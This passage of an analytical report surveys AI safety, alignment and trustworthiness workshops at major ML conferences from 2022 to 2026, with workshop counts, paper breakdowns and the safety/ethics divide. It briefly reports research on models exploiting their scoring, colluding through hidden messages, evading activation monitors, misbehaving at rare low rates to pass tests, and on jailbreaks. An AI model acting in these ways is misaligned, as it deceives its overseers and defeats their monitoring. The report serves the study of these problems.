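| NeurIPS 2023 | 58 | 0 | 0% | 1 | 2% |
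| NeurIPS 2024 | 56 | 5 | 9% | 5 | 9% |
| NeurIPS 2026 | 102 | 13 | 13% | 5 | 5% |
| ICML 2023 | 30 | 2 | 7% | 0 | 0% |
| ICML 2024 | 29 | 5 | 17% | 4 | 14% |
| ICML 2026 | 43 | 8 | 19% | 4 | 9% |
| ICLR 2025 | 40 | 3 | 8% | 2 | 5% |

In 2022, the ML safety workshop was the only one at NeurIPS to meet the narrow rule. Two of the other three titles were about trustworthy robots and other machines that act in the physical world, and the third was about trustworthy and socially responsible machine learning. None of the four words appears on the 2023 list. The only workshop in the narrow count that year was Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research (SoLaR), which covered safety along with ethics.

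ICML's 2023 program had even less. One of its two matching titles was about interpretable models in healthcare, and the other contained "Trustworthy" as part of an acronym about chatbots. The nearest thing to a safety workshop was probably the one on formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system has a certain property. In the abstract published by ICML, its organizers said they wanted such guarantees for machine learning in safety-critical uses. The workshop doesn't count under the narrow rule because its subject was a method of proof.

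The number of safety workshops jumped in 2024. ICML hosted workshops on the next generation of AI safety, human feedback for alignment, mechanistic interpretability, and trustworthy models and agents. The workshop on trustworthy models and agents meets the narrow rule because its organizers invited work on oversight, safety evaluation and preventing harmful modifications. NeurIPS hosted SoLaR again and added workshops on safe generative AI, safe and trustworthy agents, pluralistic alignment and interpretable AI.

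NeurIPS hosted two fewer workshops that year than in 2023, so a larger program cannot explain the added safety workshops. They filled places that would otherwise have gone to other subjects, while the acceptance rate was falling. This is the best evidence in the lists that chairs and reviewers had come to regard safety as an important part of the field.

The rapid improvement of language models is a likely reason. The abstract for ICML's 2024 safety workshop begins with the "meteoric rise" of general-purpose AI and the new safety problems that came with it. Researchers also needed time to form teams and write proposals after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, which may be why so little changed in 2023.

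By 2026 the narrow share had fallen at both conferences. If that share had stayed at its 2024 level, NeurIPS would have accepted about nine narrow safety workshops instead of five, and ICML about six instead of four. Across both conferences, the narrow share rose from 1 percent in 2023 to 11 percent in 2024, then fell to 6 percent. The broad share rose from 2 percent to 12 percent, then to 14 percent.

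The two rules disagree about 2026 because the word "trust" became more common in workshop titles. Ten of the 21 titles in the broad count for that year contain it, compared with three of ten in 2024. Organizers of workshops on health, video and quantum computing now describe their subjects as trustworthy. Titles alone don't show whether concern about safety has spread into other subjects or the word has only become useful in proposals.

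The fall in the narrow share could partly reflect which workshops the rule counts, but the pattern is much the same when workshops on attacks on AI models are included. The combined share goes from 5 percent to 13 and back to 7. These workshops are the hardest to classify, since an attacker who gets a model to misbehave may cause serious harm. Including them adds three workshops in 2023 (on backdoors, multi-agent security and adversarial machine learning), two in 2024 (on adversarial machine learning and on red teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and one in 2026 (on language-model security).

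A broader count could also include four borderline workshops from 2026: ICML's on compositional learning and on failures of AI agents, and NeurIPS's on verifying agents and on interpreting their behavior. That would raise the original nine to 13, and the share would fall only from 11 percent to 9 percent. Safety's narrow share fairly clearly stopped rising after 2024, but the size of its fall is less certain.

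The conferences still accepted safety workshops in between. In 2025, ICML hosted the first workshop on technical AI governance and another on putting interpretability research to practical use. Two of the eight workshops at NeurIPS's smaller site that year, in Mexico City, meet the broad rule.

### The rush to propose workshops on agents

Much of the new competition has come from proposals about AI agents. At least 60 of the 247 proposals for ICML 2026 had some variation of "agentic AI" in the title. Neu and Paquette found that many of these overlapped in their aims and even their invited speakers, and accepted only a handful to leave space for other subjects.

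Eight titles on the ICML list mention agents or agentic AI, so the acceptance rate for such proposals was at most about 13 percent, compared with at least 19 percent for all the others.

In 2024, two of the 56 NeurIPS workshops had "agent" or "agentic" in the title, and one of those was about safety. For 2026, 23 of 102 do. Agent workshops account for 21 of the 46 workshops that NeurIPS added between the two years. The number of workshops meeting the narrow safety rule did not change.

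This could have both hurt and helped safety work. Proposals on how agents fail had to compete in the most crowded group, and the chairs, who wanted a balanced program, had less space for other topics. But a workshop on agents may accept safety papers without mentioning safety in its title, and a safety angle may have helped some proposals stand out from dozens of similar ones. Agents in the Wild, which names safety and security in its subtitle, was accepted at both conferences in 2026.

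## What did workshops on language-model and agent safety admit?

Safe Generative AI, a workshop at NeurIPS in December 2024, accepted 171 papers. Judging by the titles, seven were about AI systems that pursue the wrong goals or deceive the people supervising them. Far more dealt with harmful content, privacy, bias or false answers. Other workshops had similarly broad calls for papers between 2024 and 2026, but some were narrower and focused on agents and governance. By 2026, at least one broad workshop was accepting a larger share of papers on misaligned goals.

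### What the 171 papers were about

The website of the 2024 NeurIPS workshop on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) begins with the statement that many researchers believe advanced AI could put society at risk, especially if it becomes smarter than humans. The 2022 organizers had a similar worry. The other concerns listed on the site are mostly about present-day models, such as biased content, attacks, privacy and overconfidence in what models produce. None of the ten topics in the call for papers mentioned deception, reward hacking or loss of human control.

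The organizers also wrote in the abstract on NeurIPS's *Safe Generative AI* page that no workshop had focused on this subject in the previous two years. This seems to conflict with two workshops held earlier the same year, ICLR's on secure and trustworthy language models and ICML's on the next generation of AI safety.

The table sorts each of the 171 titles by its main concern.

| Main concern | Papers | Share |
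|---|---|---|
| Misuse and attacks, including harmful content, filters and watermarks | 61 | 36% |
| Fairness, privacy and data rights, including copyright and unlearning | 51 | 30% |
| Reliability, including false answers, uncertainty and poor benchmarks | 36 | 21% |
| Misaligned goals, deception and evading oversight | 7 | 4% |
| Other, such as general interpretability and training methods | 16 | 9% |

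Another reader would classify some papers differently. The hardest to place are 14 on unlearning, which means making a trained model forget something, such as a person's private data or instructions for making a weapon. Counting all 14 under misuse would raise that group to 44 percent and lower fairness and privacy to 22 percent. The small share for misaligned goals depends less on such choices. Adding four borderline papers, including one on measuring how well AI agents can improve other agents, would raise it only to 6 percent.

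The largest group of papers tested or strengthened the safeguards that stop models from helping with harmful requests. Maksym Andriushchenko and Nicolas Flammarion found that a model trained to refuse such requests may not refuse them when they are reworded. Will Hawkins, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell found that fine-tuning a model, which means training a finished model further on new examples, could change how often it produces toxic text, even if the examples were harmless. The original developer's safety tests may therefore no longer apply after a company adapts an openly available model.

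Two other papers are typical of the groups on reliability and fairness. Xiaosen Zheng and colleagues showed that a "null model", which gives the same reply to every question, could score highly on benchmarks graded by a language model. Elinor Poole-Dayan, Deb Roy and Jad Kabbara found that language models perform worse for vulnerable users, such as people with limited English.

The seven papers on misaligned goals fit the workshop's introduction more closely. Leo McKee-Reid and colleagues found that models that had behaved honestly could start to exploit their scoring after feedback on earlier attempts, without further training. Yohan Mathew and colleagues studied how language models might collude by hiding messages in ordinary-looking text, and how to prevent it. Kaiqu Liang and colleagues addressed a flaw in the usual way of training models on people's ratings, which is that a user may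 rate advice highly and only later discover that it was bad. They simulated the consequences of the advice before collecting ratings.

The invited speakers were less varied than the papers. Yoshua Bengio, one of the organizers, gave the opening remarks, and Max Tegmark spoke next. Both are well known for warning that advanced AI could escape human control. But the organizers chose nine accepted papers for talks, and only one was about misaligned goals. It proposed making a model's internal representations of itself and of others more similar, so that the model would be less likely to deceive.

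### Trust in language models

ICLR's organizers used "trust" to cover a similar mix of topics. ICLR (2024) lists eleven topics for its workshop on secure and trustworthy language models, including privacy leaks, attacks, interpretability and false answers. Others, such as copyright protection and plagiarism detection, have little to do with preventing serious harm. Papers could be up to four pages long.

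A different team ran a similar workshop on large language models (LLMs) a year later, ICLR's *Building Trust in LLMs and LLM Applications* (2025). Its eight topics included robustness, fairness, unlearning and "guardrails and regulations". The organizers accepted 98 papers and chose eight for talks.

Several of these dealt directly with preventing harm. One was about monitoring agents for harm that depends on a sequence of steps, which a monitor that checks each step separately may miss. Another, *The Jailbreak Tax*, found that a model's answers often become less accurate after someone bypasses its safeguards. Someone estimating the danger of a bypass therefore needs to check the quality of the answers as well as whether the model gave any.

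Other papers had little to do with safety. One was about entropy in programs that turn questions into database queries. In another, researchers reported that language models use trigonometry to do addition, a striking interpretability result with no direct bearing on whether to trust a chatbot. One of the eight talks was on StochasTok, a method for improving how models handle the smaller parts of words.

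At least three papers appear on both this list and the Safe Generative AI list from four months earlier. They concern hidden backdoors in models, the leakage of supposedly anonymized text, and a way to tell whether someone has used particular hidden instructions. The rules permitted this because both workshops were non-archival. Because of this overlap, adding 171 and 98 would overstate how much separate research the two workshops attracted.

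### Feedback from people who disagree

The organizers of a second group of workshops responded to a weakness in a standard training method. Developers ask people to compare a model's answers, then train the model to produce the kind they prefer. In the abstract for ICML's *Models of Human Feedback for AI Alignment*, Thomas Kleine Buening and the other organizers criticized the "highly questionable assumptions" behind such training, including that people choose rationally and that they all want much the same thing.

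The ICML Workshop on Models of Human Feedback for AI Alignment (2024) had a narrow subject, but its organizers invited people from many fields. The call lists AI safety alongside robotics, behavioral economics and operations research, the mathematical study of how organizations make decisions. An economist who models how people make mistakes when they choose could contribute without knowing much about language models. For the second edition, Kleine Buening (2025), in *[CfP] ICML 2025 Workshop on Models of Human Feedback for AI Alignment* added the question of how to learn from synthetic feedback, meaning judgments made by a machine. In an invited talk there, Pyatkin, in *The Limits of Preferences*, argued that raters often disagree because they hold different views.

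The pluralistic alignment workshops, held at NeurIPS in 2024 and ICML in 2026, dealt with the problem that when people disagree for good reasons, averaging their ratings may produce a model that suits nobody. The abstract for the *Second Pluralistic Alignment Workshop* proposes drawing on methods institutions already use to build consensus among people with conflicting values.

Two papers from the 2024 workshop were conceptual rather than experimental. In *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time*, Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2024) argued that a system can serve a divided group by reflecting different members' values at different times. Suppose an AI system plans a shared weekly dinner for meat-eaters and vegetarians. Any one menu may disappoint somebody, but the system could still treat everyone fairly over a month. A test of a single dinner would miss this.

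*Plurality of Value Pluralism and AI Value Alignment* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) warns of "pluralistic value-washing", in which a developer lets users vary trivial things, such as a chatbot's tone, while the system applies a single set of values to everything important. The paper proposes "value cards" that would record which kinds of pluralism a system actually has. It also argues that no single version of pluralism is correct, which makes it hard to see how anyone could certify a system as pluralistic.

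Most of this work fits the definition of alignment used here, because a system can't pursue what its users intend until someone has worked out what that is. The work is less relevant to systems that understand people's wishes but ignore them.

### Agents

The Agents in the Wild workshop was first held at ICLR in April 2026 and again at ICML in July, and a third edition is on the NeurIPS program for December. The organizers say in the ICLR abstract that agents differ from earlier systems because they act by themselves and may do things nobody can undo. For example, a user can ignore a chatbot's bad advice about files, but an agent may already have deleted the files.

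The same abstract describes the workshop as the first dedicated venue for the safety and security of agents "in the wild". The claim depends on the phrase "in the wild", because NeurIPS had hosted a workshop on safe and trustworthy agents in 2024. By July the organizers had a further reason for urgency, writing in the abstract for ICML's *The Second Workshop on Agents in the Wild* that tools such as OpenClaw now let agents form their own communities with minimal human oversight.

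The first edition drew 235 submissions. Its twelve topics started with "agentic safety and alignment" and also included fairness, hallucination, and agent systems and infrastructure. The last could cover an ordinary engineering paper on making agents run faster. Organizers allowed ten pages at ICLR and nine at ICML, with a separate four-page track at both. They banned AI-generated papers but let authors use AI for assistance.

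The Workshop on Agents in the Wild organizers also welcomed papers that other venues had recently accepted, according to their call. The Safe Generative AI organizers had refused such papers. Under the newer rule, a paper could appear at the workshop after the main track had accepted it, so a paper on both programs had not necessarily started at the workshop.

One study bound for the ICLR workshop came from a competition among agents. According to Lambda's *ICLR 2026* (2026), a blog post by a cloud-computing company that took part in the research, every agent ran on the same language model, but each team wrote its own surrounding software, including prompts and fallback rules. Over 65 rounds, the researchers recorded more than 103,000 contests in 31 scenarios from fields such as finance and healthcare. Because the model never changed, they could attribute differences in the results to the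 surrounding software. This is useful because most companies that deploy agents can change that software but not the model.

Other workshops treated the reliability of agents separately from their safety. ICLR's *Agentic AI in the Wild* (2025) describes a workshop with an almost identical name, held that same spring, on uncertainty and hallucination. ICML's *Failure Modes in Agentic AI* (2026) covered errors that build up over hundreds of steps, each depending on the ones before. An agent that books the wrong flight is a topic for that workshop, unless it does so because an attacker has planted instructions on a web page, which is a topic for Agents in the Wild. In practice, one flaw may cause both kinds of failure.

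### Governance

The technical AI governance workshops were the most clearly connected to preventing serious harm. In the abstract for ICML's *Second Workshop on Technical AI Governance Research*, Lisa Soder and Kevin Wei wrote that the field, which develops tools for overseeing AI, had no consistent venue of its own.

Six of the 2026 papers came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose staff helped run the first reliability workshop ten years earlier. All six deal with how governments could restrict advanced AI and check that others were complying. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) gives their main results.

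Robi Rahman examined a loophole in rules that apply to models trained with more than a set number of operations. Regulators enforce these rules by monitoring large groups of chips, but a developer could spread the training over many small groups linked by the internet. Rahman simulated this using published experiments and found that a developer could exceed the highest current threshold, 10<sup>26</sup> operations, with less than $4 billion of hardware in groups too small to trigger monitoring. This would be unattractive but affordable for someone determined to build a leading model. Rahman's suggested remedies include tracking chips and protecting whistleblowers.

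Naci Cankaya won the best-paper award for work on checking what a data center has been running. An inspector could do this by repeating some of the data center's calculations on another machine. But chips round numbers in slightly different ways, so the results may not match exactly, and an operator could hide information in the small differences. Cankaya showed that most of these seemingly random differences come from how the operator has set up the hardware and software. An inspector who knows the setup can reproduce the output exactly, even on different hardware.

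In a third paper, Rahman and Sabiha Tajdari trained a program to recognize AI training from a chip's memory use and power consumption, without reading the chip's data. Regulators could then leave alone other uses, such as physics simulations.

These papers would have been hard to place at most of the other workshops because they deal much more with hardware and distrust between states than with how a model behaves. Rahman, Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, who each led or co-led at least one of MIRI's 2026 papers, were also on the program of ICML's *Workshop on Technical AI Governance* (2025). The call for submissions to a 2025 NeurIPS workshop on regulatable machine learning goes further into law, with topics such as liability for harm caused by misaligned agents.

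### A broad workshop with more on misaligned goals

The organizers of ICLR's *Principled Design for Trustworthy AI* workshop (2026) invited work on language, images, audio and time series. The topics cover interpretability, robustness, uncertainty and safety, and the 144 accepted papers include one on forecasting traffic. Given this breadth, one might expect the workshop to have no more work on misaligned goals than Safe Generative AI.

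By the same definition, 14 of the 144 titles (about 10 percent) concern misaligned goals, deception or evading oversight, compared with 4 percent in 2024. Including borderline papers raises the share to about 15 percent, compared with 6 percent in 2024.

Most of the 14 are about detecting misbehavior or supervising systems that might misbehave. One research team found that language models can learn to evade activation monitors, even ones they had not encountered in training. These monitors are programs that look for warning signs in a model's internal activity. *Frontier Models Can Take Actions at Low Probabilities* concerns models that choose an action very rarely. A model that misbehaved once in many thousands of attempts could easily pass a test of a few hundred. Other researchers studied how the information available to a monitor affects its chances of detecting sabotage.

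Part of the reason is probably that models changed. In 2024, a paper on AI systems sabotaging their work had to rely largely on imagined situations. By early 2026, companies were using agents for long tasks and needed to supervise them. The call reflects this with topics such as auditing a model's written reasoning and keeping an agent's long-term goals in line with its user's intentions. However, the comparison uses only one workshop from each year, and the two had different organizers and took place at different conferences. Only one of the 20 papers the ICLR organizers picked as spotlights was among the 14.

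### Fast reviews and many reviewers

All the workshops in the table below were non-archival and used double-blind review, in which authors and reviewers don't learn each other's names. They differed in how long papers could be and how quickly they reached decisions.

| Workshop | Page limit | Days from deadline to decision | Published figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure and Trustworthy LLMs, ICLR 2024 | 4 | 13 | |
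| Models of Human Feedback, ICML 2024 | 4–8 | 17 | |
| Safe Generative AI, NeurIPS 2024 | 4–8 | 7 (planned) | 171 accepted |
| Building Trust, ICLR 2025 | 2–4 or 9 | 20 | 98 accepted |
| Agents in the Wild, ICLR 2026 | 4 or 10 | 24 | 235 submitted |
| Principled Design, ICLR 2026 | 4 or 9 | 26 | 144 accepted |
| Agents in the Wild, ICML 2026 | 4 or 9 | 14 | |
| Trustworthy AI for Good, ICML 2026 | 2–8 | 23 | 237 reviewers |

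No workshop in the table has both submission and acceptance figures, so their acceptance rates are unknown. The timetables suggest that reviewers mainly checked whether a paper was sound and relevant. ICML main-track decisions take about three months, but the Safe Generative AI organizers planned to make theirs in a week, which left no time for reviewers to question authors and read their replies.

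Finding enough reviewers was another difficulty. The organizers of the Red Teaming GenAI workshop at NeurIPS in 2024 asked authors to nominate a reviewer. Because of the number of submissions, ICML's *Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) required at least one author of every paper to agree to review others, and set a minimum of three reviewers per paper. Authors thus made up much of the reviewing pool, so the people who answered a broad call also helped decide what belonged in the subject.

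Building Trust published the reviews of accepted papers, while Agents in the Wild kept all its reviews private.

### Did "safety" become a broader word?

The organizers of the 2022 workshop did not include fairness or privacy among the four headings in their call for papers. Two years later, the Safe Generative AI organizers invited work on both, and fairness, privacy and data rights together made up 30 percent of the papers they accepted. ICML (2024) included synthetic data and content moderation in its description of the next generation of AI safety, and both are everyday concerns for companies with chatbots.

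Researchers in neighboring fields also adopted the language of alignment. The sixth edition of a workshop series on algorithmic fairness, at ICLR 2026, was called Algorithmic Fairness Across Alignment Procedures and Agentic Systems. Its call for papers (Dieng (2026), in *[CFP] ICLR 2026 AFAA Workshop*) invited work on the moral foundations of alignment and on oversight of agents, but still welcomed general work on fairness.

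Workshops kept accepting papers on older problems such as bias and privacy, and a larger group of papers on deception and oversight joined them. People who wanted a narrower discussion proposed workshops with more specific names, such as technical AI governance. So the labels "safety" and "trustworthy" remained broad, and anyone looking for work on loss of control had to read the list of papers.

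### Newcomers or dilution

The best argument for a broad call is that it takes a newcomer little effort to respond. The organizers of ICML's *Trustworthy AI for Good* (2026) told authors who were unsure whether their paper fitted to "just submit". They wanted to bring together people who work on AI safety, on social uses of AI and on policy. The organizers of *Agents in the Wild* offered a four-page track partly for researchers outside the usual machine learning conferences.

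A newcomer's existing skills may be useful. Someone who has spent years removing private data from models already knows most of what is needed to try removing dangerous knowledge. At Safe Generative AI, that person could have seen a poster by Eoin Farrell, Yeu-Tong Lau and Arthur Conmy on unlearning with sparse autoencoders, an interpretability tool that breaks a model's internal activity into simpler parts. The 237 reviewers for Trustworthy AI for Good also had to read papers they might otherwise have ignored.

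But none of this shows that people changed what they worked on. To find out, someone would have to follow the newcomers' later papers and compare them with those of similar researchers who didn't attend. A privacy researcher who presents an existing privacy paper at a safety workshop and then returns to privacy work increases the number of safety papers without contributing to alignment.

There is more direct evidence for the argument that broad calls dilute the subject. About one in 24 posters at Safe Generative AI was on misaligned goals. Newcomers could reasonably have concluded that AI safety was mainly about filtering harmful text. Specialists may also get less useful reviews if most reviewers work on something else.

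The organizers of a 2025 workshop on watermarking, which hides a signal in AI-generated content to show where it came from, made the same complaint about safety. They wrote on ICLR's website that their subject "often gets lost in broader conversations" about robustness, security and safety. They responded by running their own workshop, but a specialty can do this only if its proposal is accepted, and conferences were rejecting most proposals.

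On this evidence, the broad workshops clearly diluted the subject and may have recruited people to it. Organizers can limit the dilution without giving up any recruiting benefit, because they can invite papers on many topics and still prioritize some. Trustworthy AI for Good had two special themes, one of them cooperation among AI systems, and offered a prize for the best paper on that theme. Its organizers also warned that they might reject papers better suited to another venue without reviewing them, because they had a limited number of reviewers.

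## Did the SoLaR workshops bring safety and ethics researchers together?

The organizers of most broad workshops welcomed researchers from neighboring fields, but the organizers of Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research (SoLaR), a series that began at NeurIPS in 2023, actively tried to get AI safety and AI ethics researchers talking to each other. They brought both groups onto one program, but only eight of the 60 papers they accepted in the first year dealt with both subjects. It is unknown whether the people who met there later worked together.

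### Two communities with different worries

Ethics researchers often call their field FATE, for fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics. If a company used a language model to screen job applicants, an ethics researcher might test whether it rejects more women than equally qualified men, and ask who is responsible for the harm. A safety researcher might worry more that a far more capable later model would learn to get high scores from its evaluators while hiding what it is doing.

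*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces the safety community to philosophical arguments about existential risk, which *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned into technical problems. Ethics researchers drew more on critical theory and the social study of technology. They tend to blame harm on the institutions and data behind a system, while safety researchers blame a badly specified objective.

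Roytburg and Miller describe two arguments that keep the communities apart. Ethics researchers complain that work on speculative catastrophes takes money, talent and attention away from people AI is already harming. Engineers complain that calls for justice or inclusivity are often too vague to build into a model.

The complaint about distraction is partly right, since resources such as workshop places are limited. But some work serves both communities. Roytburg and Miller point out that interpretability tools could help auditors look for bias, and that methods for consulting affected people could help safety researchers decide whose values a model should follow.

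*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared the titles and abstracts of 1,770 papers from two ethics conferences with those of 1,780 safety papers. The ethics papers dealt more with injustice and tangible harm, and the safety papers more with anticipating risks from future capabilities. Both groups wrote about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. Each community also has plenty of internal disagreement. The audience at a Stanford meeting acknowledged that neither community is uniform, according to Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024).

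Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also warn about "compartmentalized coexistence", in which groups share a venue but talk past one another. Typical signs are parallel sessions with no joint discussion and panels where people state their priorities without debating them. They prefer "critical bridging", in which people argue openly about their differences and work on problems that need both kinds of expertise.

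### Three editions

| Edition | Date | Accepted papers | Invited talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2023 | 16 December 2023 | 60 | 6 |
| NeurIPS 2024 | 14 December 2024 | 71 | 5 |
| COLM 2025 | 10 October 2025 | 25 | 3 |

The organizers did not publish the number of submissions alongside these lists, so the acceptance rates are unknown.

In the abstract for NeurIPS's *Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research (SoLaR)* (2023), the organizers promised an interdisciplinary gathering on fairness, equity, accountability, transparency and safety. The 2024 workshop's abstract is more explicit, naming the safety and FATE communities and listing collaboration between them as a goal, along with collaboration between technical and policy people. David Krueger, who had co-hosted the 2022 safety social, helped organize both workshops.

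SoLaR's 2024 call for papers invited work on bias and exclusion, on security and privacy, and on safety, robustness and alignment. The organizers assigned separate reviewers to a technical track, for experiments and mathematics, and a sociotechnical track, for subjects such as law, philosophy and policy. They said that any paper suitable for FAccT or AIES, the two main AI ethics conferences, would suit the sociotechnical track.

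The two tracks had separate reviewers, but the organizers divided papers by method rather than by community, so safety and ethics papers could share a track. Experiments on gender bias and on jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) both belonged in the technical track, while a philosophical paper on alignment went to the other. But an ethicist who writes about institutions would probably not have reviewed any safety experiments. Roytburg and Miller recommend mixed review panels for this reason.

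The 2023 workshop had a mix of speakers. Deborah Raji spoke on measuring real-world harms, Andy Zou on jailbreaks that work on many models, and Anton Korinek on economic disruption. Owain Evans, who had co-written a paper for the workshop on whether models can detect that they are being tested, spoke about reasoning in language models. Sara Hooker moderated a panel of four (NeurIPS, *Panel on Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research*, 2023).

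The 2024 panel came closest to bringing the two communities together. It was about whether it is socially responsible to keep pursuing more capable, general-purpose language models, and safety and ethics researchers have different reasons to say no. SoLaR's program lists Yoshua Bengio, Jeff Clune and Margaret Mitchell, who is known for work on AI ethics, as panelists, and Jakob Foerster as moderator. The panel lasted an hour, which is enough time to find out where people disagree but probably not to plan a research project.

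### Did anyone explain the move?

SoLaR moved from NeurIPS to COLM, the Conference on Language Modeling, in Montreal in 2025. COLM is newer and more specialized than NeurIPS. SoLaR (2025) links to the NeurIPS 2024 edition but gives no reason for the move, and neither does SoLaR's *Submission Guide* (2025). The guide's list of topics is nearly the same as the year before.

NeurIPS may have turned the workshop down, since it had rejected most proposals in 2024. The organizers may just as well have preferred a conference where everyone works on language models. Nothing they published shows which explanation is correct.

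The theme continued at NeurIPS in 2025 with ResponsibleFM, a workshop on responsible foundation models. It listed Bengio and Diyi Yang among its keynote speakers, and both had taken part in SoLaR at NeurIPS.

The COLM edition was much smaller, but it still mixed the two subjects. David Duvenaud spoke on how institutions and states might seek power after very advanced AI arrives, and Yulia Tsvetkov spoke on the safety and ethics of AI agents in health. One paper on SoLaR's *Accepted Papers* page clearly needed both kinds of expertise. Yubin Ge and colleagues found that they could make models more biased and toxic by presenting misread social science as evidence that stereotypes are beneficial. Such an attack is a safety problem, and ethics researchers have studied the resulting harm for years.

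### What the 2023 workshop accepted

The table below sorts the 60 papers from 2023 by the topics in their abstracts. "Safety" covers misuse, deceptive or misaligned behavior, alignment methods and how models work internally. "Ethics" covers bias, fairness, privacy, data rights and accountability. "Both" covers abstracts with topics from each list.

| Subject | Papers | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
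| Safety | 25 | 42% | Finding the parts of a model that produce lies |
| Ethics | 17 | 28% | Detecting subtle misogyny in film subtitles |
| Both | 8 | 13% | Jailbreaking GPT-4 in less common languages |
| Neither | 10 | 17% | Testing whether GPT makes irrational bets |

Safety papers outnumber ethics papers only if interpretability counts as safety. Eight of the 25 safety papers are mainly about the inner workings of models, and without them safety and ethics would have 17 papers each. The papers under "neither" include two on identifying machine-written text, which could be counted as either safety or ethics. Moving four borderline papers to "both", such as one on learning from annotators with different values, would raise that category's share to 20 percent.

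By either count, SoLaR was much more balanced than a typical safety workshop. The organizers attracted a substantial number of papers from each community, which is hard to do when each has other venues, but far fewer that combined safety and ethics.

Even the count of eight is high, because it includes two papers that cover both safety and ethics without examining how one affects the other. One is a survey that lists safety and fairness among seven kinds of trustworthiness, and the other collects principles for guiding language models.

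In SoLaR's best paper, "Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4," Zheng-Xin Yong, Cristina Menghini and Stephen Bach translated harmful English requests into languages with little training text. GPT-4 gave usable help 79 percent of the time because developers had done too little safety training in those languages. That neglect used to hurt mainly the people who speak them, but now anyone with a free translation tool can exploit it. The paper is the best argument in the series for bringing safety and ethics researchers together, because it shows that an inequality ethics researchers would recognize had become a security risk for everyone.

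Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues addressed the overlap between safety and ethics research theoretically, arguing that "alignment" can mean almost anything until researchers state which behaviors they care about and who gets to define them.

The organizers also chose 16 papers as spotlights. Nine were on safety, three on ethics, one on both (the jailbreak paper) and three on neither. A safety paper was about twice as likely as an ethics paper to become a spotlight, but with so few papers the difference could easily be due to chance.

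The safety and ethics papers share only one author, David B. Emerson, who helped write a software tool for examining large models and two papers on bias. However, only a handful of people had more than one paper in these two groups, so hardly anyone could have appeared in both.

### A larger map of who works with whom

Roytburg and Miller looked for the same separation across the wider field. They began with 102,329 papers from the 2020–2025 proceedings of twelve venues: NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, five language-processing venues, the two ethics conferences and a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. They left out the 2025 proceedings of NeurIPS and ICML, which were not yet available.

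They then searched for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms. In a test on 225 papers, keywords alone had false-positive rates of 41 percent for safety and 56 percent for ethics. So they had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read each matching title and abstract and keep only papers mainly about safety or ethics. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. About a third of the papers came from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR.

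The labels still came from the keywords. An abstract with only safety terms counted as pure safety, one with only ethics terms as pure ethics, and one with both as mixed. By this rule, 45 percent of the papers were pure safety, 46 percent pure ethics and 9.5 percent mixed. SoLaR's 13 percent is similar, but the two sorting methods differ too much for a close comparison.

Roytburg and Miller limited their co-author network to the 4,564 people with at least two papers. They found that 83.1 percent of co-author links joined two people from the same group, a measure called homophily. If people had chosen co-authors without regard to group, the share would have been roughly half.

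The figure is weak evidence of a deep divide, because Roytburg and Miller label authors by their papers, and the same papers create the links between authors. When two people write about reward hacking together, the paper links them and also makes both more likely to be labeled safety authors. Someone who has written only safety papers can't have written with someone who has written only ethics papers, because the shared paper would give at least one of them a mixed record. The cross-group links in the study must therefore involve authors with mixed records whom Roytburg and Miller assigned to one side. They checked their result by shuffling the labels at random, but shuffling also breaks the connection between labels and shared papers, so the check can't rule out that the labeling method produced the apparent divide.

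Mixed authors are also far more common than the headline suggests, making up 51 percent of the people in the network. Half of those who publish repeatedly on these subjects have used terms from both lists, though few do so in a single paper. Some of them may not have worked in both fields, since a researcher who uses "interpretability" (a safety term) in one abstract and "transparency" (an ethics term) in another counts as mixed.

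Roytburg and Miller also counted how many pairs of authors are connected through a chain of co-authors, a test less open to this objection.

| Links in the chain | Two safety authors | Two ethics authors | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| Up to 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| Up to 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

Safety and ethics researchers look more like one loosely connected field than two isolated ones. Within five links, 16.9 percent of safety–ethics pairs were connected, compared with 21.5 percent expected with random labels, so there is some separation. But an ethics author is slightly more likely to be connected within five links to a given safety author than to another ethics author. At seven links, the gap between cross-group pairs and the average for pairs within a group is no longer statistically significant.

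### Who connects the two groups?

Roytburg and Miller found that a small number of well-connected authors link the communities. They looked at the shortest chains between safety and ethics authors and asked how many pass through the people with the most co-authors. The top 1 percent, about 46 people, are on 58 percent of these chains, and the top 5 percent are on 88 percent. (The study's abstract attributes the second figure to 5 percent of papers, but the analysis is of authors.)

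Most of this concentration is unrelated to safety and ethics, because in almost any scientific field a few senior people with many students and projects connect everyone else. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels, the top 5 percent were still on 86.4 percent of the chains and the top 1 percent on 52.9 percent. With the real labels, those shares are between two and five percentage points higher.

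These people may still matter a great deal. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 best-connected authors from the network, homophily rose from 83.1 to 90.7 percent. But someone with many co-authors isn't necessarily trying to connect the two fields. A professor may supervise one student on jailbreaks and another on fairness without the two students ever discussing their work.

### What a workshop can show about collaboration

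An accepted-papers list can show that both communities were willing to submit to the same event, and who came back. At least a few people took part in SoLaR more than once. Yejin Choi was an invited speaker in 2023, an organizer in 2024 and a co-author of an accepted paper in 2025. Kirk presented work in 2023 and returned as a speaker.

But people who return to SoLaR were probably already interested in both safety and ethics. As with the broad workshops, only a comparison with similar people who did not take part could show whether SoLaR changed anything. The best comparison group would be authors whose papers it narrowly rejected, but the organizers would need to share their rejected submissions. The comparison would also need to cover several editions, because new partnerships between safety and ethics researchers are rare and take a year or more to produce a paper.

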